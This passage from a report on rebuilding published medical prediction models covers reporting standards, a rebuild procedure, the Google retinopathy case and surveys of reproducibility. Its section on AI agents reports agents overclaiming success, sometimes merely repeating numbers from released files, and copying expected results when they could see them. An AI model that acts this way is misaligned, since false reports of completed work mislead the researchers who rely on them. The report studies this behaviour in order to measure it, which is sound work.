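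The Institute of Medicine committee's own 2012 recommendations are broader. They cover tests that use large sets of molecular measurements and are intended for clinical use. Developers should confirm such a test on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes until they have fixed the procedure. They should put the data in an independently managed database and make the code and the fully specified procedure "sustainably available". They should also define the test precisely, including the measurements, the computation and the intended use. Once a trial of the test begins, nobody should change the test without returning to the validation stage and getting approval from an ethics board.

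The committee believed that its recommendations could have prevented the problems at Duke. Coombes did not think that compulsory release of data and code would have been enough. The two views are compatible because the committee also recommended other safeguards. Blinding was probably its strongest safeguard against altered labels, since people who don't have the outcomes can't edit them. The European researchers who supplied the data for the drug-combination study had sent Duke unblinded files.

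The Institute of Medicine committee allowed companies to submit the code for a commercial test to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review instead of publishing it. The committee examined six commercial tests in its case studies. Laboratories had developed two of them, Oncotype DX and the heart disease test Corus CAD, for their own use without FDA clearance, and both had published computational models. Of the four tests that the FDA had cleared, only AlloMap had a published model. Laboratories that skip FDA review need a publication to justify their claims, whereas companies with a cleared test can rely on a review that the public doesn't see.

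The National Cancer Institute (NCI) turned these principles into 30 criteria in 2013. They cover specimens, laboratory methods, the model, the design of the trial, and ethical and legal questions. Most are outside the scope of rebuilding, but four bear on it directly:

- Under criterion 14, every step from preprocessing to cutpoints must be locked down. McShane and colleagues explain that developers should record the whole procedure in a dated document, identify the programming languages, software versions and hardware, and have the scripts ready for inspection.
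- Criterion 15 requires developers to document why repeated runs give different results, as well as to show that the predictor works on one patient at a time. For a random forest, they can fix the random seed or save the exact trees. If the results still vary too much, the model is unsuitable for clinical use.
- Criterion 18 concerns tests on new patients. Developers need signed and dated proof that they had fully specified the predictor before anyone released the test data.
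- Criterion 19 requires a search for published letters, corrections and retractions. At Duke this would have turned up the 2007 letter about the one-row shift.

These criteria are about as demanding as a standard for predictors can get, but they apply only to trials in which a predictor influences patients' treatment. They require only that the trial's sponsors and overseers can inspect the scripts and data, and describe public access as "desirable". A predictor can therefore meet all 30 criteria without its scripts and data being available to anyone else.

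### TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI covers any study that develops or tests a prediction model for patients, whatever the method. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist, which was written mainly for regression formulas and should no longer be used. An international panel rated 65 candidate items, and the final checklist has 27.

Unlike this report, TRIPOD+AI uses "predictor" for a single input, such as age or the activity of one gene, and calls the whole procedure a "prediction model". It also uses "evaluation" for what most papers call validation.

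The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) gives more detail on each item. Those that matter most for rebuilding are:

| Item | What authors have to report |
|---|---|
| 7 | Preprocessing and quality checks |
| 9b | Every input, with its unit, its categories, and how and when they measured it |
| 12a | How they divided the data, with confirmation that no patient is in both the training and the test set |
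| 12b | Any rescaling or transformation of the inputs |
| 12c | The type of model and every step in building it, including tuning |
| 15 | The form of the output and any cutpoints, with the reasons for them |
| 18e | Whether and where the data are available |
| 18f | Whether and where the analysis code is available |
| 22 | The full model, as a formula, code, a file or an online service |
| 27a | What a user should do when an input is missing or of poor quality |

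Items 18f and 22 both mention code and are easy to confuse. Item 18f covers the code for cleaning the data, building the model and measuring its performance, which readers need to refit the model and reproduce the results. Item 22 covers whatever a user needs to compute a score, since its purpose is "to allow predictions in new individuals". A team that posts its training scripts without a trained model has addressed 18f but may not have addressed 22.

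Item 22 applies only to papers that develop a model. Researchers who test somebody else's model report under item 12g how they computed its predictions, and should print the equation if there is one. This helps readers who can't get the original, because a later paper by another team may contain the version that worked.

Reviewers can score a paper against the list with the system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), which updates an older one to include the new items.

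### Standards for machine learning in biology

DOME (data, optimisation, model and evaluation), which Walsh and colleagues published in *Nature Methods* in 2021, covers supervised machine learning in biology, where a program learns from examples with known answers. It fits a paper on predicting what a protein does, for example, better than TRIPOD+AI, because most of TRIPOD+AI's items about care and patients would not apply. Under DOME, authors describe where the data came from, how they split them and whether similar examples ended up on both sides of the split. They also list the algorithm, its settings and its inputs, and report whether the data, settings and software are available.

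Heil, Hoffman and colleagues took a different approach in the same journal in the same year, in *Reproducibility standards for machine learning in the life sciences*. They set three levels for what authors release:

- **Bronze:** the data, the trained models and the code are public.
- **Silver:** in addition, one command installs all the software that the code needs, the authors have written down the key details of the analysis, and random steps give the same result each time.
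- **Gold:** one command reruns the entire analysis.

A reviewer can check these levels by testing whether the command works, rather than relying on judgment. Unlike TRIPOD+AI, however, the levels don't require authors to define the inputs. A gold release may rerun perfectly on the authors' data without telling users whether to code women as 0 or 1.

### What each standard secures

The table compares what the standards require for the parts of a predictor that others need. "Publish" means authors must publish the part itself. "Describe" means a description is enough. "State" means authors must report whether the part is available, but it doesn't have to be. "Inspect" means the sponsors and overseers of a trial must be able to see it. A dash means the standard has no specific requirement.

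| Standard | Inputs | Preprocessing | Scoring rule | Samples | Code | Trained model | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAME (2001) | Publish, for the whole chip | Describe | – | Publish | – | – | – |
| REMARK (2005) | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | – | – | – |
| Baggerly and Coombes (2011) | Within the code | Within the code | Within the code | Publish | Publish | – | – |
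| Institute of Medicine (2012) | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish, or give a reason | Publish, or give a reason | Within the scoring rule | – |
| NCI criteria (2013) | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Describe | Describe | State | Describe; state for the data | State | State | Describe |
| DOME (2021) | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe; state for the data | State | State | – |
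| Heil and colleagues (2021) | Within the code | Within the code | Within the model | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish, from silver up |

The table has no column for frozen parameters because none of the standards lists them by that name. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a fully specified procedure includes them, since it covers normalisation and every parameter, and the NCI's lock-down includes them too. Under the Heil levels, a reader can recompute them from the training data, but not if the data are private. Publishing the means and reference distributions matters most in that case.

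For a predictor meant for patients, the most useful combination is TRIPOD+AI for the text and the silver level for the files, plus a table of frozen parameters. If the data can't be public, authors can still release everything else the silver level requires. The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* lists TRIPOD+AI as the reporting guideline for prediction models. Some studies also need a related guideline, such as CLAIM for medical images, CONSORT-AI for trials that test an AI system, or TRIPOD-LLM for large language models. Anyone who plans to use the predictor to choose patients' treatment should read the NCI criteria before building it, because it is hard to prove afterwards that a model was locked down on a certain date.

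### How a paper can comply and stay closed

Most of the requirements in the table have two gaps. A paper can often meet them by describing an item instead of publishing it, and "not available" is also an accepted answer. The made-up predictor with genes POPDC1 and ADISSP shows how many of the requirements a paper can meet this way.

| TRIPOD+AI items | A statement that would meet their wording | What the reader still lacks |
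|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12b | "We took logarithms and centred each gene on its training mean." | The base of the logarithm; the means 7.0 and 5.5 |
| 15 | "We classed patients with a probability above 0.5 as responders, a threshold we set in advance." | Nothing |
| 18e | "We cannot share the data because the patients did not consent to it." | Every reading and label |
| 18f | "The code is the property of our company and is not available." | The order and details of the steps |
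| 22 | "The model is proprietary. The company scores samples for a fee." | Both weights and the intercept |

A paper with these five statements can tick every box in the left column, and no reader could compute a single probability from it.

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* tells authors to make all their data-cleaning code available and to avoid platitudes such as "Data available upon reasonable request" unless they explain what counts as reasonable. If a model is not public, they have to report how outsiders can get access to it. The Institute of Medicine committee also allowed exceptions. It wrote that authors should document the reason if some part of the data or code can't be made available, but it did not set out which reasons are good enough.

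There is a case for letting authors answer "no" when a checklist asks whether their data are public. A guideline that demanded public data would shut out most research on hospital records, and an honest "no" is more useful to a reviewer than silence. The editor can see what is missing and refuse the paper or ask for a substitute, such as toy data or a deposit with a third party. The Institute of Medicine committee suggested that companies could leave confidential material with a body like the FDA. But allowing a "no" works only if somebody acts on it, and in many cases nobody compares the completed checklist with the files.

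### TRIPOD-Code

A new guideline, TRIPOD-Code, is meant to improve what authors report about code. In *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, published on 10 February 2026, Pollard, Sounack and colleagues set out how they would produce it. TRIPOD+AI has a single item on analysis code, and the team points out that authors have little guidance on what makes shared code clear enough to use. The new checklist will supplement TRIPOD+AI and cover the code's software dependencies, its licence, and whether the code is modular, tested and reproducible.

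The plan has five stages. The first is the survey described in the previous section, which covers 380 repositories of code for published prediction models. Next, at least 200 researchers, clinicians, editors, funders and others will rate possible items in up to three anonymous rounds. About 15 participants and the organisers will then meet to vote again on the items that at least 70 percent of raters supported, using the same threshold. The organisers will test a draft on authors, students, reviewers and editors before publishing the final version.

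The team planned to publish a protocol, a review and a checklist. The protocol and review are out, but the checklist does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Until it is, the parts of a code release listed in the previous section are a reasonable substitute, since the review that measured them is also a source of candidate items for the checklist.

Two of the team's decisions will limit how much the checklist can help with rebuilding. First, Pollard and colleagues treat sharing a trained model as separate from sharing code, and may refer authors to other standards for sharing models. Second, the checklist will again be a reporting guideline, so if the final items keep the protocol's wording, a team could comply by reporting that its code has no tests. That would still be an improvement, since readers now usually find this out by looking at the code. The organisers include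 lead authors on the original TRIPOD guideline, which should help with adoption.

### What journals and funders make compulsory

Journals have the longest record of enforcing data deposits. In 2002 the *Nature* journals began requiring authors to deposit microarray data in a public archive before submitting a paper, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*. Brazma reported that most scientific journals had made MIAME a condition of publication by 2009. According to GEO's current guidance, many journals and funders require compliance with MIAME and MINSEQE. For a gene expression predictor, authors are therefore most likely to have to release the raw data.

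Rules on clinical data are weaker. Since 2018 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required papers on clinical trials to include a data sharing statement, but authors may state that they will not share their data. A predictor's labels usually come from clinical records, so a reader may have all the microarray data from a trial but be unable to tell which patients responded to treatment.

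Rules on code vary by journal. *Cancer Informatics* was early in expecting authors to provide the source code they had used to find and test biomarkers, and *Standards of Excellence and Open Questions in Cancer Biomarker Research* also discusses publishing a table of training and test labels. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* at one time required only a statement of whether authors were willing to share. In 2026 the stricter journals include *npj Digital Medicine*, whose rule on missing code is described in the previous section. Rules that specifically require a trained model or frozen parameters seem to be rare, so authors who do only what is required will often release enough for others to start refitting the predictor but too little for them to apply it.

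Funders can do more than journals because they can act before the research begins. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted them to require and pay for the release of data, analysis plans, code and full procedures, at publication or, if nothing was published, at the end of the grant. This has happened only in part. In January 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, which includes the NCI, began requiring grant applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. Applicants name any special software needed to use the data, but the policy does not require them to publish their analysis code. The NCI also announced in 2013 that it would use its 30 criteria when reviewing proposals for trials, so teams seeking its support for such trials have to take them seriously.

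Somebody also has to check that authors follow the rules. The Institute of Medicine committee cites the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking*, an economics journal that required authors to deposit data and code in an archive from 1996. Over the next seven years it published 193 papers that fell under the rule. Authors deposited something for 69 of them, and other researchers could replicate the results of 14. The committee proposed that journals refuse papers on complex biomarkers unless somebody independent has certified that the data and software are available. For authors who volunteered, *Biostatistics* ran their code on their data and marked the paper with an R if the results came out the same.

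## Rebuilding a published predictor step by step

How long it takes to rebuild a predictor depends on what its authors released. With complete materials, the work can be quick. Boulesteix and colleagues, who specialize in random forests, obtained everything they needed for ten published predictors. Four took less than an hour each to rebuild, four took between one and four hours, and two took longer. With incomplete materials, there is no limit to how long the work can take, as Baggerly and Coombes found with the Duke predictors.

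### The procedure

1. Choose the task. A hospital that wants to score its own patients only has to apply the predictor. A researcher who doubts the published AUC has to reproduce it, and one whose data lack an input has to refit.
2. List the documents that the task requires and mark the missing ones. Search beyond the paper and its supplement, in corrections, the code repository, patents, earlier papers that the methods section cites and later papers by teams that used the predictor. A patent, for example, corrects the misprinted rescaling rule of the 21-gene score.
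3. Count the samples and inputs. Suppose the authors of a 12-gene predictor report 120 patients, but the repository holds 126 samples. The extra six may be exclusions, repeat samples or patients from another study. If only 11 of the 12 genes turn up in the data file, the last one probably has an outdated or damaged name.
4. Rerun the preprocessing on one raw file. Many repositories also hold the authors' normalised data, so compare the two versions gene by gene before processing the rest. Differences only in weakly active genes suggest another background correction, or another constant added before the logarithm.
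5. Rebuild the score for one patient by hand, keeping every intermediate value, and then run the calculation for everyone.
6. Compare the results with the authors' in the order of the calculation: inputs, weighted sum, probability, class and finally AUC. The error lies in the first stage that differs.
7. Write to the authors about the gaps that affect the result.
8. Record every guess, starting on the first day.

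### Compare patients before AUCs

The table shows published and rebuilt scores for ten invented patients. The cutpoint is 0.5.

| Patient | Outcome | Published score | Rebuilt score | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | responder | 0.90 | 0.35 | no |
| 2 | responder | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes |
| 3 | responder | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes |
| 4 | responder | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| 5 | responder | 0.30 | 0.90 | no |
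| 6 | non-responder | 0.65 | 0.15 | no |
| 7 | non-responder | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes |
| 8 | non-responder | 0.25 | 0.30 | yes |
| 9 | non-responder | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| 10 | non-responder | 0.10 | 0.65 | no |

Both predictors classify eight of the ten patients correctly, and both have an AUC of 0.88. But the published predictor misclassifies patients 5 and 6 and the rebuilt one misclassifies patients 1 and 10, so they disagree on four patients. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.08.

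Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a rebuilt predictor matches the original, even in larger samples. Two predictors that are each right for 80 percent of patients can disagree on up to 40 percent of them. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 32 percent.

If a rebuilt predictor is missing only its intercept, its weighted sums still have a correlation of 1 with the original's, so a high correlation doesn't prove a match. Subtracting one set of sums from the other shows the missing constant.

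When a paper doesn't include scores for individual patients, the next best check on a rebuilt predictor is the number of responders and non-responders the original classified correctly. The AUC is a weaker check, but it is stronger when reported to more decimals, and a third decimal is easy to add. A test set with 34 responders and 99 non-responders has 3,366 pairs of one responder and one non-responder, so the AUC can take 3,367 values if no scores are tied. About 34 of those values round to 0.88, but only three or four round to 0.880.

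### Set the tolerance first

Rebuilders should decide what counts as a match before they see the result. Otherwise, whether they consider a gap of 0.03 in the AUC small will depend on whether they hope for success or suspect an error.

Applying a predictor is deterministic, so the rebuilt and published scores should agree except for rounding in the printed parameters. A weight printed as 0.47 can be anything from 0.465 to 0.475, which changes the weighted sum by up to 0.04 when the input is 8. Across 16 such inputs, the errors could total 0.64, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The errors usually cancel in part, so a move from 0.50 to about 0.52 is more typical. A rebuilder who finds larger gaps should look for another cause.

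Refitting a random forest needs a wider tolerance, such as the range of results across several random seeds. Even with the original data and code, Boulesteix and colleagues reproduced the published error rates exactly for only four forests and got slightly different rates for another four.

### Find out which guesses matter

Most papers leave out several details, many of which make no difference. Suppose the invented 12-gene predictor has a published AUC of 0.83, and its paper leaves out three details. The rebuilder can guess all three, then change one guess at a time and keep the others fixed to find out which ones affect the AUC.

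| Missing detail | Options | AUC with each | Patients who change class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added before the logarithm | 0.1 or 1 | 0.83, 0.83 | 2 of 120 |
| Centre of each gene | training mean or median | 0.83, 0.82 | 3 of 120 |
| Gene with two probes | average or brighter probe | 0.83, 0.76 | 21 of 120 |

Only the choice of probe is worth writing to the authors about. When several choices matter, the rebuilder also has to try them in combination, because one may change the effect of another.

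Trying many combinations of missing details can produce a false match. Six details with three options each give 729 versions of the predictor. If their AUCs are spread evenly between 0.74 and 0.86, about 60 will round to 0.83, and at most one of them is the published version. A match therefore needs to be confirmed with something the search did not use, such as the number of patients in each class or the result on a second test set. The search for the Duke cisplatin cell lines was convincing because the cell lines it found reproduced an entire heatmap.

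### Patterns that point to a cause

| Pattern in the rebuilt results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| AUC far below 0.5 | Reversed outcome labels or a wrong sign | Look up several patients in the original study |
| No signal in the listed inputs, but a clear one in their neighbours in the data file | Shifted rows | Match inputs by identifier instead of position |
| AUC matches, but nearly everyone is in one class | Missing intercept, wrong means or another cutpoint | Compare the average score with the published one |
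| Log values are all 0.69 times the authors' | Natural logarithms instead of base 2 | Recompute one value by hand |
| Most patients have the same score | A floor hides the variation, or a default value replaces a missing gene | Count the different values of each input |
| Scores match for one hospital but not another | Separate normalisation or batch correction | Compare the inputs by hospital and run date |
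| AUC well above the published one | Training patients in the test set | Search for duplicates |

An AUC slightly below 0.5 can easily arise by chance. With 20 responders and 40 non-responders, the AUC of a useless predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so 0.42 is unremarkable. An AUC of 0.17 is four standard deviations below 0.5, which is too low to put down to chance. Reversing the labels changes an AUC of 0.83 to 0.17, so if the published figure is 0.83, reversed labels are almost certainly the reason. If 1 minus the AUC is still far from the published figure, as with the Duke cyclophosphamide predictor, something else must be wrong as well.

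The rebuilder should check the original trial records before flipping the labels and reporting success, because the authors may be the ones who misread the coding.

To test for shifted rows, the rebuilder counts how many of the listed genes differ between responders and non-responders. In a list of 50 genes unrelated to response, two or three will differ at the usual 5 percent level by chance. If three differ in the list as printed and 41 differ after every entry moves down one row, the printed list is probably off by one row. This can happen when one program counts a file's heading line as a row and another does not. The rebuilder should also try other shifts, say up to five rows each way, and expect only two or three genes to differ after each.

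### Writing to the authors and keeping a log

It is best to sort the guesses before writing to the author, who is more likely to answer two questions than twenty. The most useful request is for the test patients' scores, which fit in a short file. Questions about method should offer concrete options, such as "Did you average the two probes for this gene or use the brighter one?", and give the result of each. One author told Boulesteix and colleagues that the paper already described the predictor in enough detail. A good reply is to show that two readings of the same sentence give different results.

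Many authors never reply. Boulesteix and colleagues waited eight weeks, sent the same message again and waited another eight weeks before they gave up.

The log needs a line for each guess, with the missing detail, the options, the choice, the reason for it, its effect and any answer from the authors. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, similarly requires the agent to choose a reasonable default when the instructions omit a detail and to note it in a comment in the script.

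### A rebuild without the code: Google's retinopathy classifier

In 2016 a Google team published a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on two test sets. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, chose to rebuild it because it was influential and the Google paper described its methods in unusual detail. The Google team had not released its code.

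Most of the original images were also unavailable. Google had trained on 118,419 photographs from three hospitals in India and EyePACS, a US screening programme. Voets and colleagues used 57,146 EyePACS photographs from a public competition on Kaggle. They trained the same type of neural network and averaged the predictions of ten copies, as Google had done. They tested the result on 8,790 other Kaggle photographs and on Messidor-2, a public set of 1,748 images that Google had also used.

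| Test set | AUC, Google | AUC, rebuild | Sensitivity, Google | Sensitivity, rebuild | Specificity, Google | Specificity, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (different images) | 0.991 | 0.951 | 97.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 84.7% |
| Messidor-2 | 0.990 | 0.853 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 93.9% | 71.2% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly labels healthy. The figures are for the cutpoint each team chose for high sensitivity. On Messidor-2, the rebuilt classifier wrongly labeled 28.8 percent of the healthy cases as diseased, compared with 6.1 percent for Google's.

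Voets and colleagues had to guess or replace many details. Google's eye doctors had graded each image several times, but the Kaggle images had one grade each. The Kaggle set had no grades for macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina that Google had counted as a reason for referral, so the rebuild used a narrower definition of disease. A team member who is not an eye doctor judged which images were too poor to use. The team also chose the range for scaling pixel values and the rule for stopping training.

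Google's settings for training and for altering the images appeared in another paper after the rebuild had begun, and the team then retrained everything. Voets and colleagues say that this improved their results considerably, and conclude that a method description is incomplete without such settings. *Replication study* (2018), the team's earlier version, reported AUCs of 0.94 and 0.80, but it already cited the published settings, so the later gains can't all be credited to them. The team also noted there that the published settings didn't include the normalisation method.

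The original team suggested further causes in private messages. It thought the most important was that a network trained on one collection can overfit to that collection's cameras and patients, which had changed the AUC by as much as 10 percent in the team's own experiments. The rebuild also used per-patient Messidor-2 grades, taken from the worse eye, so a healthy eye could be labeled diseased.

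Voets and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between their results and Google's came from the data, the settings, a mistake of their own or a fault in the original work. They did not think the gap disproved Google's findings, since other teams had built accurate retinopathy classifiers. Both teams tested on Messidor-2, so if Google had published its model's score for each of the 1,748 images, Voets and colleagues could have compared the two models image by image.

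A later result makes the public training images a less likely explanation for the weaker performance of the rebuild by Voets and colleagues. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.976 on Messidor-2 for a network trained on the Kaggle collection. The network used a different method, so it is not a second rebuild, but it shows that the public images can support a far better classifier than theirs. No newer full rebuild of Google's classifier seems to be well known.

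### What AI agents can rebuild

AI agents, programs that use language models to write and run code by themselves, can now do much of this work. How well they do it depends on what they are given.

Two studies gave agents the authors' code where it existed. *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes Paper2Agent, which turns the functions in a paper's code into tools that a chatbot can call. Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM, the test on 100 machine learning papers.

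Three other studies had agents write the code themselves. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, with every result removed. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and biology. Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, used five studies of Alzheimer's disease.

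| Study | What the agent received | Task | Best result | Patient predictors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Paper and code | Answer 30 questions with a genomics model | 30 correct | No |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and whatever the authors released | Reproduce one result per paper | 41% with code, data and weights; 15% without code | No |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and description of methods | Refill the papers' tables | 63% of papers graded A or B | No |
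| *PaperBenchX* | Paper, task description and software | Reproduce one key experiment per paper | 14% fully reproduced | No |
| Dobbins and colleagues | Patient data, abstract and methods | Reproduce 35 findings | 53% per study on average | Patient data, but no predictors |

The scores are not comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ. Kohler and colleagues gave an A for numbers within 2 percent of the original and a B for those within 20 percent. In *PaperBenchX*, a full reproduction needed more than 90 percent of the points on a detailed scoring sheet.

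**Applying with code.** The genomics model in the Paper2Agent test was AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Paper2Agent built 22 tools from its code in about three hours, checked them against reference results and locked them. The agent then correctly answered all 15 questions from the model's tutorial and all 15 new ones. Claude Code, a general coding agent with the same code but no prepared tools, correctly answered 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones. An agent that writes new code for each question can make a new mistake each time.

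Salunkhe and colleagues chose the target number and the tolerance for each paper before any agent started. A separate language model then traced each reported number back to the program run that had produced it. The agents claimed success in 128 of 400 attempts, but this check confirmed only 73. In nine attempts, the agent had only repeated a number that came with the released files. At least 58 of the 73 successful runs used the paper's main script, compared with 160 of 299 failed ones.

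In RECLAIM, the papers with code were not the same as those without it, whereas *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two agents the same 2014 social science study with increasing amounts of information. Without the original code, one agent exactly matched at most 1 percent of the numbers in a single table, and the other at most 40 percent. With the code, both matched all of them. The agents could still reach the study's broad conclusions from the methods section alone.

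Kohler and colleagues found much the same on more papers. The best agent got the direction of an effect right in 91 percent of cases, and over 80 percent of its estimates fell within the original's margin of error. But only about a fifth of the papers earned an A. All 48 papers had already passed a check by people who ran the original code, so irreproducible results don't explain the low grades. A predictor needs more than the correct direction, because a small change in score can move a patient near the cutpoint into a different class.

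In *PaperBenchX*, the evaluators deleted each agent's output and reran its code from scratch before scoring it. The best of ten agents, GPT-6-Astra, earned 59 percent of the points on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 experiments. Another 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The agents did well at setting up and running the experiments but worse at producing results that supported the paper's claim. On one optics task, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running the simulations but 42 percent for the results.

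**Biomedical predictors.** None of these five studies asked an agent to rebuild a predictor for patients. Judging by their names, the five biology tasks in *PaperBenchX* concern subjects such as protein folding and the spread of tumour cells. Dobbins and colleagues came closest because they used patient records, but they asked agents to reproduce findings such as the median age of a group. They counted an average or percentage as reproduced if it was within 1 of the original. No agent used exactly the same statistical methods as the original study, and the agents used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best language models.

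Other studies had agents build medical predictors from scratch. In *ReX-MLE* (2025), agents entered 20 past medical imaging competitions, and most of their entries ranked below nearly all the human ones. Eight months later, in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) reported that agents built competitive models on four public imaging benchmarks. Rebuilding a published model is a different skill, because the agent has to find the normalisation the authors used rather than choose any that works. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often agents can rebuild patient predictors without the original code.

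### Whether agents make documentation less necessary

Agents can fill some gaps by trial and error, for example by trying 27 combinations of undocumented choices overnight. But they can't work out a fact that appears nowhere in the materials. One of the social science papers didn't specify which number in the data stood for Democrats. One agent wrongly assumed 100, and another correctly assumed 200. An agent would face the same problem with a column of unexplained zeros and ones in a predictor's outcome file.

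Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of errors to gaps in the papers or contradictions between papers and their code. A language model assigned these causes, and human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined, so the exact share is uncertain. The stronger agents made fewer errors of this kind because they guessed correctly more often. Correct guesses help a reader who needs an answer, but the gap in the paper remains.

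Better documentation also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of 97 large bioinformatics tasks, found that agents' most common error was selecting results by their own criterion instead of the stated one.

Agents are probably more useful to authors before publication. Authors can give an agent the manuscript and the files they plan to release, ask it to score ten test patients, and compare its scores with their own. They should run the test several times and have the agent list every default it chose. If the runs differ, the manuscript may have left something out. The average attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, and applying a finished predictor should cost less than RECLAIM's training runs.

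The authors need to hide the expected scores from the agent, because Kohler and colleagues found in early versions of their test that agents with access to the results often copied them. The list of defaults matters more than the final score, because a strong agent may reach the expected score by guessing every missing detail correctly. The agent itself can also cause differences between runs. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the same task with the same agent, 25 to 32 percent of the estimates differed by more than the original margin of error.

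Miao and colleagues suggest measuring a paper's reproducibility by how easily it can be turned into a working agent. This mainly tests the code. Authors can also have an agent compare the manuscript with the code, since the two often disagree. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) found authors' code that differed from the written method, and caught formula errors by checking rebuilt results against the published tables. In RECLAIM, the released settings for seven papers contradicted the papers' text.

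A failed test does not prove that the documentation is poor, since the best agent in RECLAIM failed on most papers even with code, data and weights. The outcome labels can also be wrong even if the test succeeds.

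## How often published predictors can be rebuilt

*Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) tested 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each paper. They reproduced two in principle and six in part or with some discrepancies, and failed to reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were not available. The discrepancies came mostly from incomplete annotation of the data or incomplete descriptions of the processing and analysis.

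The analysts at least partly reproduced 8 of 18 papers, or 44 percent. With so few papers, the true rate for similar work could be between about 25 and 66 percent. The study covered microarray papers in general, not only predictors.

Few later surveys have recomputed results. Most check something quicker, such as whether a paper links to code or prints its model. Suppose 100 papers describe predictors, 40 share code, the code runs for 20, and 10 of those give the published result. The success rate is then 10 percent of all papers, 25 percent of those with code, or 50 percent of those whose code ran. A paper may also share no code but print a formula that any reader can apply. Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same outcome in the same kind of paper.

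### Random forests, before and after an email

Boulesteix and colleagues followed a set of published predictors to see whether their results could be matched. They searched *PLOS ONE* for medical and health papers from 2014 and 2015 with "random forest" in the abstract and found 51. They dropped 21 that were mainly about the method or used forests for something other than prediction. Of the remaining 30, 16 used molecular data, 7 used images, 6 used clinical records and 1 used motion sensor readings.

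| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest usable from what the authors had published | 2 | 7% |
| Forest usable after writing to the authors | 10 | 33% |
| Reported errors matched exactly | 4 | 13% |

One of the two usable papers linked to an online tool, and the other supplied both data and code. Nineteen papers published no material, eight posted only data, and one posted only code. Two more linked to their data, but the links no longer worked, although the papers were at most about two years old.

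The team wrote to the other 28 papers' authors. Nine never replied, even to a reminder, and two passed the request to somebody else who didn't reply. Seventeen answered, and eight of those sent enough to produce the forest. Five of the remaining nine stopped replying after the first exchange. Of the other four, one wasn't allowed to share the forest, and another required a written proposal, which the team decided not to submit. A third considered the paper's description sufficient. The fourth had never meant doctors to use the forest and regarded its accuracy as an upper limit on what a simpler, more interpretable model might achieve.

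The team got all ten forests to work, although three of the eight sets of code needed small changes, such as corrected file paths. Besides the four exact and four close matches, the team counted the online tool as perfectly reproducible because it gives every user the same predictor. Including it would raise the number of exact matches to five. The team couldn't check the last forest because the preprocessing needed specialist knowledge.

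In the ten successes, a reader could obtain the forest, but not necessarily score a new patient from raw measurements. The team did not consider preprocessing when it counted these successes, although most of the 30 papers needed a lot of it. A hospital could therefore probably get from a raw file to a class with fewer than a third of the papers.

Other conditions also made rebuilding easier than usual. *PLOS ONE* encouraged authors to publish their data more strongly than most journals did. The papers were recent, so email addresses still worked and software had not become obsolete. The people rebuilding the forests were experts in the method. Boulesteix and colleagues therefore consider their rates optimistic, and they warn that 30 papers are too few for a precise estimate. Their result of 2 out of 30, for example, is compatible with a true rate between 2 and 21 percent.

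### What happens when readers write to authors

The success rate of eight out of 28 requests, or 29 percent, may also be higher than an ordinary reader would get. The requests came from a professor of biostatistics who explained that they were for a research project on how scientists share their predictors. Authors may be slower to answer somebody they suspect of looking for errors.

A larger test from another field had a lower rate. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025) reports what happened when 118 authors, whose reviews pool the results of several trials, were asked for the data file and code for one analysis each. Twenty-two (19 percent) sent some or all of the data, after 37 days on average. Five declined, eight emails could not be delivered, and 83 authors never responded. The data in such reviews usually come from published trials,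 so patient privacy can't explain many of the missing replies.

A reply to a request doesn't always bring the material. One radiology team had written that its trained networks were available on request. When Lee, Lee and colleagues asked for them (*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, 2025), the team answered readily but required a signed agreement that limited how the networks could be used.

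In the random forest survey, the rate was 7 percent without contacting authors and 33 percent after contacting them, for the same papers. Nearly all the surveys below counted only what the papers and their supplements contained, so the 7 percent is the right figure to compare them with.

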